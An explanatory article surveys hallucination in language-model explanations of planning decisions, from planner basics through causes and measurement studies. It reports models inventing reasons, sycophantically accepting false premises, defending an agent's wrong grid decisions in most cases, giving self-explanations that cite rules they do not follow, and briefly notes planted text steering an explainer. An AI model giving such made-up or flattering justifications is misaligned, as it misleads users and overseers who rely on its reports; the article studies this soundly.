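# Hallucination in Language-Model Explanations of Planning Decisions

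## What is an explanation of a plan, and when is it a hallucination?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with deciding what to do and in what order. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions, or a schedule, that meets a set of goals under constraints, such as which truck carries which parcel or when a rover drills and when it powers down. The output is a bare list of steps. People who have to act on the list or answer for it often want to know why the plan has those steps, and increasingly a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate more text) writes the explanation. The system that provides the explanation is called the explainer. Its explanations read well whether or not they are true. Researchers call an explanation a hallucination when it is false or has no basis.

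*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. An explanation of a plan has no single source text to check it against. It can misreport the plan, the rules the planner worked under, or the reason one option was chosen, and it can get all of these right and still be wrong about the world. Telling these errors apart requires knowing roughly how a planner works.

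### What goes into a planner and what comes out

A planner starts from an initial state, a goal, a set of actions and a measure of cost. Each action has preconditions, which determine when it may happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes. *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) uses a delivery problem in which a driver must bring meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer. Loading takes one minute and crossing the bridge takes twenty. Only small trucks may cross, and the meat spoils after 21 minutes without refrigeration. The actions, constraints, costs and goals together make up the planning model. The resulting plan is a list of actions, each with a start time and a duration.

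The planning model describes what the actions do but not which to prefer during the search. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017), which set out much of the agenda for this field, quotes a maxim that models should hold "axioms, not advice". The model may therefore explain only part of why the planner went one way rather than another. The rest of the explanation is in the search record, which shows what the planner tried, in what order, and what it rejected.

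There are several types of planners. Classical planning assumes that every action has exactly the effect specified in the planning model, so the plan is a fixed sequence of actions.

Constraint-based scheduling finds a time for each activity that somebody has already chosen. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes a scheduler that takes in each activity's priority, duration, energy use, allowed start times and required equipment. Two activities that both need the arm, for example, cannot overlap, and the battery must never fall below a set charge.

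Planning under uncertainty does not assume that actions always work. It usually uses a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, give the example of a slippery grid where a step to the right lands on the intended square with probability 0.8 and otherwise drifts sideways. The solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. In their setting, the value of a state is the best achievable chance of reaching the goal from there, and the value of an action is the chance of reaching the goal after taking that action and then acting optimally. When a problem is too large to compute these values exactly, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can estimate them by simulating many possible futures. Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026),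 in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, use MCTS to route a simulated rover, whose speed varies unpredictably, past three drill sites within 24 hours.

### What people ask

When people question a plan, they mostly ask why, and they usually have an alternative in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and about 90% of the total were contrastive, of the form "why this and not that?". The most common question, asked 75 times, was why an action was in the plan at all. Another 35 questions asked why the planner had used one action instead of a particular other. The sample was small, and the study concerned cases where the questioner already understands the planning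 model. People who don't understand the model ask different questions. In a project on automated drilling, the same researchers report, users began with broad questions about the model and asked about particular choices only once they trusted it.

The answer to a contrastive question depends on the alternative the asker has in mind, even when it is unspoken. Krarup and colleagues retell the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied that the money was there. His reply answers "why banks and not grocers?" but not "why rob anyone?".

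Users also ask "why not?", "what if?", "can I?" and "how could I get this instead?" Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, gathered this set of questions by interviewing the future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. The standard way to get an honest answer to such questions is to force the alternative into the problem and plan again. Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, give the example of a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, put away two pallets. Tom drives away from a shelf with a pallet still on it, and a user asks why he doesn't pick it up. Forcing him to do so gives a plan that takes 23.504 time units, compared with 20.003 for the original, so the odd-looking move was quicker. The comparison is imperfect, however, because in the new plan Tom lifts the pallet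 and puts it straight back down, which is probably not what the user meant.

Fox and colleagues warn that an answer can be true but uninformative. "Because it got me closer to the goal" fits any step of any plan. They argue that people who ask why believe the system knows something they don't and want to learn it. Their expectation that a reason exists also makes an invented one easy to accept.

### Who asks, and what they can check

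*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) divides the audience for explanations of plans into end users, domain designers (who build the planning model) and algorithm designers. An account of the search steps suits algorithm designers, who have to debug the search, but an account based on the planning model is better for the other two groups.

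The end user acts on the plan or lives with its results. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) includes among end users people who are only affected by the plan and may never have used the system. End users know their own circumstances and wishes well and can compare the plan with them, but they may not know which constraints the model contains.

A domain expert knows a field such as logistics, transit or lunar ice. The domain designer is often a domain expert, and so are the scientists for whom Ho and colleagues built their rover assistant. Those scientists can tell whether a drill site is worth the trip. They want to know how much ground the rover covers and how likely it is to overrun, but the planner maximises a single reward, made up of points for drilling, surveying and arriving minus penalties for time. They can't check a statement about that reward against what they know.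 The algorithm designer, by contrast, can read the search record line by line but doesn't know whether the ice map makes sense.

No one on this list is in a good position to catch every kind of error, and a false explanation does the most harm when the person who receives it is the least able to check it.

### One afternoon, one clash

Fouilhé and colleagues illustrate their system with a parent who has three goals: go shopping (S), cook dinner (C) and take the children to their sports match (M). Cooking and the match both fall in the evening, and the parent cannot do both. A plan can contain S with C, or S with M, but never C with M. (C and M form what the literature calls a conflict set, a smallest group of goals that no single plan can meet.)

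The parent also has preferences, expressed as points: 3 for the match, 2 for cooking, and 1 for shopping. Shopping and the match together earn 4 points, while shopping and cooking earn only 3. Neither the planner nor the explainer receives these points. The parent decides which goals to insist on, and the planner works out whether a plan exists for them.

Suppose the parent insists on the match, and the planner returns a plan with shopping first and the match in the evening. A true explanation of why the plan leaves out dinner would be that cooking and the match both need the evening, that the parent asked for the match, and that cooking would mean giving up the match. The first part is in the planning model, the second is in the planner's input, and the third part follows from the model, which allows no plan with both cooking and the match.

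Suppose the explainer answers that the shopping takes up the evening. This misstates the plan, and it is the easiest error to catch, because anyone with the plan can see that the shopping comes earlier.

Or suppose the language model answers that the kitchen is not free until eight, but the planning model contains no such constraint. Someone has to check the planning model to discover this, because a plan lists what will happen, not what the rules forbid. The check is easier in planning than in most fields, since a planning model is a finite list, and a constraint that is not on the list cannot have shaped the plan. This holds even if the kitchen really is in use until eight.

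The explainer could also wrongly say that skipping the shopping would leave time for both dinner and the match. This claim is about an alternative, so reading the plan does not settle it. To check it, one has to run the planner on the changed problem, with C and M both required, which returns no plan. (In the warehouse, "Tom can't pick up the pallet" would be the same sort of error, because he can, though the plan then takes 3.5 time units longer.) This mistake probably does the most harm in practice, because the parent may cancel the shopping and gain nothing.

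The planner kept the match because the parent insisted on it. The most tempting false answer is that it kept the match because the match matters more. The match does matter more to this parent, who would also prefer this plan, but the planner did not have the points and so cannot have used them. A parent who believes the false answer will assume that the system weighs the family's preferences and may stop weighing them, although only the parent does so in this set-up.

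If the parent had insisted only on the shopping and the match had ended up in the plan anyway, the reason would lie in how the search ran, and could be found only in the search record. The Mars scheduler's plans can also depend on how the search ran. It places activities one at a time in order of priority and never moves or removes one within a run, because the rover's processor is too slow for second attempts. An activity can therefore be left out because an earlier one took its slot, even though another order might have fitted both. The true explanation would then be that the activity came too late in the queue, not that the constraints rule it out, and the planning model's constraints alone would not reveal this.

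*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planners that work with people, grants that an explanation reconstructed after the decision could be called a lie, because the account it gives played no part in that decision. But the book reserves the word for statements that the system knows to be false.

### Faithful to the planner, true of the world

Liu and colleagues use an example to show why "false" is not a sufficient definition of hallucination. A passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a language model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who works on general knowledge questions would call it correct. Liu and colleagues therefore propose settling three things before using the word: the reference that decides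 what is true, the part of it that the language model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources disagree. One then splits the output into single claims and marks each as true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

For a plan there are four possible references: the plan itself, the planning model, the search record and the world. Chakraborti and colleagues list near-equivalents of the first three as the raw material of explanations. Agreement with what the planner computed, so with any of those three, is faithfulness. Agreement with the world is factual accuracy. If the sports club moves the match to the morning and nobody updates the planning model, "cooking and the match clash" remains faithful and is no longer accurate. "The match matters more to you" is accurate and unfaithful. (Repairing the first kind of gap is a subject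 of its own; one part of it, model reconciliation, brings a person's picture of the problem closer to the planner's.)

The same distinction applies to systems that recommend films. *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that suggests *The Bourne Identity* because people with similar tastes liked it. If an explainer says the system chose the film for its likeness to James Bond, its description of the film is reasonable, but its account of the system is false. If it says of a different recommender that the link with *Casino Royale* is a shared setting in Paris, it gets a fact wrong.

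An older vocabulary instead divides hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. As *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines them, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the supplied material, as when an article reports that regulators approved a vaccine and the summary says they rejected it. An extrinsic hallucination can't be confirmed or refuted from that material. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes hallucination from factuality by how each is checked. Checking factuality requires an outside authority, while checking for hallucination requires only a comparison with the evidence the model should have used.

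Liu and colleagues would mark an unverifiable claim as unknown and not count it as a hallucination. That seems too lenient for explanations of plans. If the explainer says that dinner is out because the children will be tired, we can't tell from the supplied material whether they will be. But by saying "because", the explainer also claims that tiredness figured in the planning, and we can tell from the planning model that it did not. It is therefore sensible here to define a hallucination more widely, as a statement in an explanation that is false or that isn't supported by anything in the plan, the planning model, the search record or the supplied documents.

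When a result calls an explanation "faithful", it may also mean faithful to the planning model, not to how a policy chose its action. Gross and Spieker test language models on claims such as "this action is the best one here" or "this state is a dead end", and they compute the exact answers from the MDP. The best action may differ from the one a given policy took, and identifying it doesn't explain why the policy acted as it did. Gross and Spieker call success on such questions a necessary condition for faithful explanation, but it is not sufficient.

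### True and still misleading

An explanation can be bad even if everything in it is true. In an example from Krarup, Coles and colleagues, a delivery takes longer with Truck 2 because of a weight limit on the bridge. An explainer asked why it takes longer can correctly reply that Truck 2 has to take a longer route, but this only describes the difference and leaves out the cause.

They test such a "because" by measuring the gap in cost between the two plans, deleting the suspected condition from the problem, planning both again and measuring the new gap. The score is 1 minus the new gap divided by the old. Suppose cost is measured in minutes, and Truck 1 needs 40 while Truck 2 needs 60. If both need 40 without the weight limit, the score is 1 and the limit explains the whole difference. If a gap of 5 minutes remains, the score is 0.75 and something else is involved. A second measure is how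 much the deletion improves the original plan, because deleting every goal would also close the gap but explain nothing. The researchers asked 20 people to explain differences like this one and found that people do so by abstracting conditions away.

Omission is harder to pin down. Suppose the parent, with the match already in the plan, asks, "Can I cook dinner?", and the explainer replies that there is time to cook this evening. This is true, because a plan that includes cooking exists, but that plan leaves out the match. In the sample answers Fouilhé and colleagues had from human planners, the planners always took "can I?" to mean "without giving up anything I already have". On that reading the right answer is no, because cooking would mean giving up the match.

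An explanation has to leave things out, and Maes and colleagues say explicitly that a faithful explanation need not be exhaustive. They object to framing that gives the listener a wrong picture of how the system works. The parent who hears that there is time to cook expects an evening with both dinner and the match, but a checker that reviews the reply claim by claim will find nothing false.

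## How does a language model come to invent reasons for a plan?

Many explainers work in stages. A language model turns the user's question into a formal query, a planner or solver computes the evidence, and a language model puts that evidence into words. Simpler explainers skip the computation and prompt the language model with the plan and the question. Errors can occur at any stage and look much the same in the finished explanation, so it helps to follow a question through each stage.

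### A correct answer to the wrong question

If a parent's plan already includes a sports match, the right answer to "Can I cook dinner?" is no, while the right answer to "How can I find time to cook dinner?" is to cancel the match. If the language model mistakes the first question for the second, it tells the parent that they have to cancel the match, which they had never considered doing, and the planner would confirm that answer.

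In the system that Fouilhé and colleagues built, GPT-4.1-mini sorts questions by type and matches them to the user's goals. The researchers reviewed 100 questions by hand and found that the model got both right in 91. In most of the failures, the model either asked for a clarification it did not need or treated a new question as a follow-up, answering from the conversation so far instead of running the new computation the question required. Skipping the computation is more dangerous because the answer contains no new evidence from the planner. Users typically responded to these failures by asking again. The 91% does not cover goals that users state in their own words, because the researchers had switched off the component that translates them so that all participants faced the same problem.

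*U-Define* (2026) gives examples of errors in such translations. One constraint required that the cook get at least one snack while cooking. The correct formula requires a moment when cooking is under way and the cook gets a snack. The language model's formula required only that the cook get a snack at some point, so a snack at breakfast would satisfy it. If the cook asks why no snack came during cooking, an explainer that relies on the formula will reply that the plan meets the requirement. Four translations dropped an "and" or an "or" in this way. None of the errors involved time operators such as "eventually".

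Language models get most translations right. *TESS* (2026), a system that plans household tasks, translated 96.0% of tasks correctly. The 40 errors could leave the system with no plan, or with a plan that did not do what the user asked. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), a comparison that uses goals from video-game testing, attributes some translation failures to the ambiguity of ordinary language. A better model will not always prevent these failures, because sometimes only the user knows what they meant.

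### A question with a false premise

*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that chooses and orders the subjects of a computing degree to suit the job a student wants. The degree starts in autumn and lasts six semesters, with four subjects in each. For a future software engineer, the planner puts Programming Fundamentals in semester 2. Programming Techniques and Object Oriented Programming both require it and run only in spring (semesters 2, 4 and 6). Operating Systems Programming is compulsory, runs only in autumn, and requires either Programming Techniques or Object Oriented Programming.

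A student who asks why Programming Fundamentals is not in semester 4 can get a real reason. If it were, the next subject in the chain could not start until semester 6, and Operating Systems Programming would need a seventh semester, which the degree does not have.

The researchers then asked the same question about semester 3. Programming Fundamentals could move there without making the plan any worse. Programming Techniques can stay in semester 4 and Operating Systems Programming in semester 5, though some other subject has to move to semester 2 so that each semester still has four. The language model had both the plan and the problem data, but it replied that the change "would violate prerequisite timing for other subjects that are scheduled earlier". In the part of the plan that the researchers print, no subject before semester 4 requires Programming Fundamentals. The model never tested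 whether the change was possible, whereas the researchers' own method has a solver look for constraints that rule it out, and the solver finds none.

Lera-Leri and colleagues attribute the invented reason to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what the user seems to assume. This is plausible, but a single example can't establish it. Prerequisites usually determine the order of subjects in a degree, so a model might produce the same sentence without deferring to the student. Whatever the cause, the situation must be common in planning, because many problems have several equally good plans, and a user can ask why the planner didn't choose a different one when there was no reason for the choice.

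Research on factual questions suggests that models handle false claims less accurately when the question takes them for granted. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) measures this on a scale from 0 to 4, with higher levels taking the claim more for granted. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-OSS 20B fell from 72.7% accuracy at level 0 to 15.5% at level 4. Moderate reasoning raised its level 4 accuracy only to 29.6%. Qwen 3 8B held up better with reasoning, falling from 80.0% to 55.2%. "Why is this subject not in semester 3?" takes for granted that a reason exists, so it probably belongs near the top of the scale.

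Models differ widely in how often they make up answers to questions with false premises, such as questions about things that do not exist. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a small model that runs on the user's own device did so for 69.1% of 110 such questions, about 43 percentage points more than Gemma, a comparable small model. The device model could decline to answer and did not handle every question badly. It abstained on the other 30.9% of the false-premise questions and wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones.

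One possible solution is to ask the model to check the premise first. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tries this with real questions from Reddit, half of which have false premises. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and unsound ones 0.84, a gap too small to be much use. All of these are small models answering questions about the world, so their error rates may not apply to larger models or to plans. Planning also allows a better check, which is to put the subject in semester 3 and run the planner again.

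### Filling the gap from general knowledge

An explainer that lacks the evidence to answer a question goes wrong even when the question's premise is sound. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) built an explainer of this kind in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*. Their agent follows electricity demand on the German grid and each hour raises output, lowers it or leaves it unchanged, in steps of up to 5 megawatts (MW). It looks four steps ahead to give each possible action a score called expected free energy. The score is lower for actions that should keep the agent's estimate of demand accurate and bring about its preferred outcomes. The agent's rule is to choose the action with the lowest score.

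A program then fills in a prompt and has the language model explain in one sentence why the agent chose its action. The prompt contains the previous estimate of demand, the latest reading, the updated estimate, the forecast for the next hour, the gap between the forecast and the agent's expected estimate, and a label for the action, such as "decrease generation". It leaves out the size of the step and the scores that determined the choice. The model can therefore describe the situation accurately but can only guess at the reason for the action.

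The language model's guesses come from general knowledge of how people run power grids. The researchers found that the models explained poor decisions as caution about cost, smoothing of demand or following the forecast, although the prompt contained no costs. The claim in the parent's example that the kitchen is not free until eight would arise in the same way, as did a time buffer that a language model invented in the lunar rover study by Ho and colleagues. Training gives a language model a good idea of what usually constrains a kitchen, a rover or a power station, but a typical constraint sounds just as convincing when the planning model does not contain it.

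### From "or" to "and"

A language model that is given the right evidence doesn't need to guess, but it can still misstate that evidence when putting it into words. For the semester 4 question, Lera-Leri and colleagues gave GPT-4o the relevant constraints and the links between them. One constraint was that Programming Techniques or Object Oriented Programming must come before Operating Systems Programming. GPT-4o wrote that both subjects "need to be completed before taking Operating Systems Programming", although the constraint required only one of them.

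The researchers present this explanation as an example of one without imprecisions or mistakes. Its conclusion is right, since both subjects run only in spring and semester 4 is too late either way. But a student who believes the explanation will think they have to take Object Oriented Programming, which is optional and not in their plan. The error is easy to miss because the rest of the explanation is true.

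Rewording can also lose detail. When GPT-4o was given the same constraints without the links between them, it wrote that "university rules may restrict when certain subjects can be taken". Its prompt had listed which subjects did not run in autumn and which did not run in spring. A student could have checked those details against the timetable, but can't check the vaguer version.

To count such errors, someone must compare each clause with the evidence behind it. Fouilhé and colleagues did not attempt this for the part of their system that words the answers, and they describe measuring the correctness of a summarised explanation as the main challenge. Their 91% figure therefore measures only how well the system understood questions.

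### Defending a bad decision

A false premise can also come from a designer's prompt. Raval and colleagues selected hours in which their grid agent had chosen badly. They counted an action as wrong if it went against the next change in demand and an action in the opposite direction had a better score. It is hard to see how an agent that always picks the best score could have passed over a better one, and the researchers do not explain it. The agent's steps are tiny compared with a grid of about 50,000 MW, so a wrong action here is a poor choice among those available and does no real harm.

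They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 20 such cases each, in a prompt that presented the action as the agent's deliberate choice. GPT-4o and Claude each defended the wrong action in 16 cases (80%), and Gemini did so in 19 (95%).

In one case the latest demand reading was 49,840 MW, the forecast was 50,210 MW, and the agent lowered output. Demand then rose to 50,920 MW. Claude explained that the agent was "anticipating a softer next-hour load relative to current generation". Nothing in the model's input supported that reason, because the forecast was higher than the latest reading and the prompt gave no figure for current generation. Raval and colleagues argue that none of the failures were hallucinations in the linguistic sense, because the explanations quoted the numbers and the direction of the forecast correctly, but that judgment is too generous in this case.

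The study used two other triggers. In one, the researchers added 600 MW to each demand reading for ten hours, which pulled the agent's estimate off by up to 490 MW. None of the 30 explanations from those hours questioned the readings. GPT-4o described an increase in output as a routine response to rising demand. The explanations were faithful to the agent but repeated its error about the grid. However, the drift was under 1% of the grid's capacity and may have been too small for any monitor to detect. The researchers did not test whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught it. In the other, they planted text in the explainer's input data, which could steer its output to an extent that varied between models.

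Raval and colleagues warn that their prompt inflates the rates at which models defend errors. They ask the model why the agent chose the action, which presupposes a good reason, and tell it to focus on practical implications, "not the math", which discourages it from checking the numbers. They therefore call the rates upper bounds. They have not run a comparison with a neutral prompt that asks whether the action fits the data. A critic could object that the models gave a justification because they were asked for one. The researchers accept that the prompt skews the measurement, but reply that people write such prompts this way in practice.

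With only 20 cases, a rate of 80% is compatible with anything from 58% to 92%, so the study can't rank the three models. All the cases come from about eight days of data, and the records don't show how the researchers selected them. The explainers were also unreliable in ordinary hours, when Claude scored 78.0% and GPT-4o 66.3% on a combined measure of quality. Still, the study supports the claim that a language model will often justify a poor decision when the prompt presents it as sound. The designer's wording also affects every explanation the system produces, whereas a student's mistaken question affects only one.

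### When the language model made the plan

In all these cases a separate program made the decision, so somebody could in principle look up what it had computed. Other systems have no such program, and the language model plans by itself. The prompt gives the situation, the goal and often a list of allowed actions, and the model writes the steps as text. Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues describe this approach in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (2025). They judged the models of early 2025 too unreliable for long plans and recommended combining them with traditional planners. The same model can then be asked to explain its plan, and *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) includes a version of the planner that adds a generated explanation to each plan.

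A reader can still check such an explanation against the plan and any rules in the prompt. But the model leaves no search record or scores for the alternatives, so the reader can't see why it preferred this plan. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the writing of the explanation. It also points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations when it gets the same prompt twice. One run is therefore weak evidence of how the model decides.

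The remaining test is whether the explanation predicts what the model does. If a model says it would have included dinner had the match been an hour earlier, one can move the match and ask for a new plan in a fresh conversation. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on simple yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a house costs more than $1.5 million given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They asked each of seven models to change the input so that its own answer would flip. They had already collected each model's answer for every possible input, so they knew exactly which changes would flip it.

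With no further instructions, the models usually found a change that worked, but it was far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always succeeded, but when it had to turn a cheaper house into one above the threshold, it proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time, which doesn't show where the threshold is. The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would work. On the task of predicting income from age and education, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36% because the models made changes that were too small. Across all models and tasks, they found the smallest possible change only 14.9% of the time.

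The evidence for other explanations of the failure was weak. Answers near the line were somewhat unstable, but when the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed changes failed under every wording. The stronger reasoning models were also good at measuring the size of a change. But in 30 reasoning records from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the researchers found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer. It reasoned as though some other system would make the prediction. Telling it to predict its own answer raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for knowing what it would do in another conversation.

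That does not make self-explanations worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had other models predict how a model would answer a slightly altered question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. They express the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the benefit is 30%, because accuracy rose by 6 of the 20 percentage points it could have gained. The benefit ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by outside models, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that models have some access to how they decide.

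However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were misleading enough that every predictor got the next answer wrong. In a traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A planner that explained itself like this would give its user a rule it does not follow.

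Training can make a model's descriptions of its own behaviour more accurate. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model when its description of its behaviour matches what it does in separate conversations, an incentive that ordinary training lacks. In one experiment, a model learned to imitate coins with different biases and then had to report each bias. On coins left out of this training, the match between reported bias and actual flips (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. In another, Llama-3.1-8B described which requests it would refuse, and an outside model used the description to write requests that Llama should refuse. Llama refused 36% of them before the training and 92% after it.

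Nobody has shown that this method works for plans, where a choice can depend on dozens of interacting constraints. Without safeguards, the models tended to settle on descriptions such as "be safe", which fit almost any behaviour. Training can also produce a match by changing the behaviour to fit the description, rather than the description to fit the behaviour. Pres and colleagues warn that the method may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words. A planner trained this way could produce worse plans even as its explanations improve.

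### Why models guess

In most of these cases, the language model could have answered that it did not know or that there was no reason. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues offer a general account of why models guess instead in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), and give the details in their preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

During pretraining, a model learns to produce text like the text it has read. It can learn grammar because grammatical patterns recur constantly, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has seen it once or never can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The researchers prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge statements as true or false, minus corrections that are small when wrong answers far outnumber right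 ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. For facts without a pattern, they estimate the minimum rate of false statements from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that models learn this preference.

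This account fits the grid explainer's missing scores well. The scores of one agent in one hour are not in any training text, so if the prompt omits them too, the model can only guess, and its training has favoured guessing. The account also helps explain the response to the semester 3 question, because the question resembles an exam question, and exam questions have answers. It explains the other errors less well, because GPT-4o's prompt contained the "or" and Claude's contained the rising forecast. Kalai and colleagues attribute mistakes of this sort to models that are poor at a task. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" even though the word was in its prompt, while a reasoning model from the same company spelled the word out and counted correctly. But their account does not specifically explain why a model accepts a premise that the evidence in its prompt contradicts.

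If incentives are part of the cause, changing them should help, and some evidence suggests it does. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests specify how confident a model should be before it answers. At a threshold of 90%, a right answer would gain one point, a wrong answer would lose nine, and abstaining would score zero, so answering would raise a model's expected score only if it was more than 90% sure.

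An explainer can often do better than abstain, because the planner can compute the answer. For example, the planner can check whether Programming Fundamentals fits in semester 3, whereas a model has no way to work out a stranger's birthday.

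## How often are the explanations wrong when the model has only a description to go on?

The invented prerequisite in the degree plan and the invented time buffer in the rover study show that false explanations occur, but not how often. To measure how often, researchers have to ask a language model many questions and know the right answer to each. Several groups have done this with models that had a written description of the problem, and sometimes a log of events, but no access to a planner or solver.

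Human raters are an unreliable source of right answers. Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, asked people to rate explanations of loan and diabetes-risk predictions, and told them to count anything beyond the supplied information as incorrect. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Even the three most consistent experts reached only 0.018 on factual correctness, compared with 0.466 on whether the explanation fitted the conversation. (This measure can also come out low when nearly all the ratings are alike, so the experts may have disagreed less than it suggests.)

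### An exact answer key

Gross and Spieker use probabilistic model checking instead of human raters. A model checker is a program that takes a complete formal description of a problem, here an MDP, and computes the exact probability of an outcome by examining every reachable state. The language model is given a question and a description in words of the environment and current state, but not the computed probabilities. It replies in a fixed format so that a program can compare its answer with the computed one.

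A problem small enough to work by hand shows what the answer key contains. Three tiles of ice lie in a row, with the start on the left and the goal on the right. A hole lies below the middle tile, and there are walls everywhere else. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. An agent that runs into a wall stays where it is, and there is no time limit. The agent is on the middle tile.

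The obvious move is right, but it carries a 0.1 chance of slipping into the hole. Pushing up against the wall usually achieves nothing, but a slip can only take the agent to the left tile or to the goal. From the left tile it can walk back without risk. An agent that keeps pushing up will therefore reach the goal eventually, so the value of the middle tile, V(s), is 1. The value of each action, Q(s,a), is the average value of the tiles it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

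- **Up:** 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1
- **Right:** 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- **Left:** 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- **Down:** 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2

If a language model answers "right, because the goal is next to the agent", the reason is sensible but the action is wrong. Right would be best if the agent had only one move left, with a 0.8 chance of success compared with 0.1 for up. The correct answer depends on the exact objective as well as the map.

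Gross and Spieker ask ten kinds of question, some of which involve dead ends or bottlenecks. A dead end is a state from which the agent cannot reach the goal (V = 0). A bottleneck is a state that every successful run must pass through. The model checker tests for a bottleneck by making the state inescapable and computing whether the agent can still reach the goal from the start. The answers for the ice example are below.

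| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is success from the middle tile? | Certain |
| Is the middle tile a bottleneck? | Yes |
| What is the best action there? | Up |
| What is the worst action there? | Down |
| How do all four actions rank? | Up, then left and right in either order, then down |
| Do the middle tile and the hole include a bottleneck? | Yes, the middle tile |
| Do they include a dead end? | Yes, the hole |
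| Which of the two is more promising? | The middle tile |
| Which of the two is safer? | The middle tile |
| Which of the two is the bottleneck? | The middle tile |

The study covers seven environments. Three are familiar exercises: Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes; ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river; and measuring out water with jugs. In the other four, the agent delivers an item, trades stocks, controls the water level behind a dam, or schedules jobs of uncertain length to meet a deadline (job-shop scheduling). Only Frozen Lake and the river crossing have bottlenecks.

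The researchers limited each category to 20 test cases and favoured difficult ones. For the best-action question, difficulty is 1 minus the share of available actions that are best, so the ice example has a difficulty of 0.75. Favouring difficult cases had a modest effect. In 220 comparisons with randomly chosen cases, the difficult ones produced a lower score 75 times, a higher one 61 times and the same one 84 times.

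All ten questions concern facts that an explanation needs. The study did not grade prose explanations, so a model with a perfect score could still word its explanation badly.

### Nearly perfect on puzzles, close to guessing on schedules

Qwen3.5, which reasons step by step, averaged 0.85 across the seven environments, and Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.70. Random answers averaged 0.51. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, averaged 0.43, though it did about as well as random answers on randomly chosen cases.

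An explanation usually depends on several facts of this kind. If a model got each of three facts right with probability 0.85, independently of the others, it would get all three right 61% of the time. Errors probably cluster in the harder problems, which would raise that figure somewhat.

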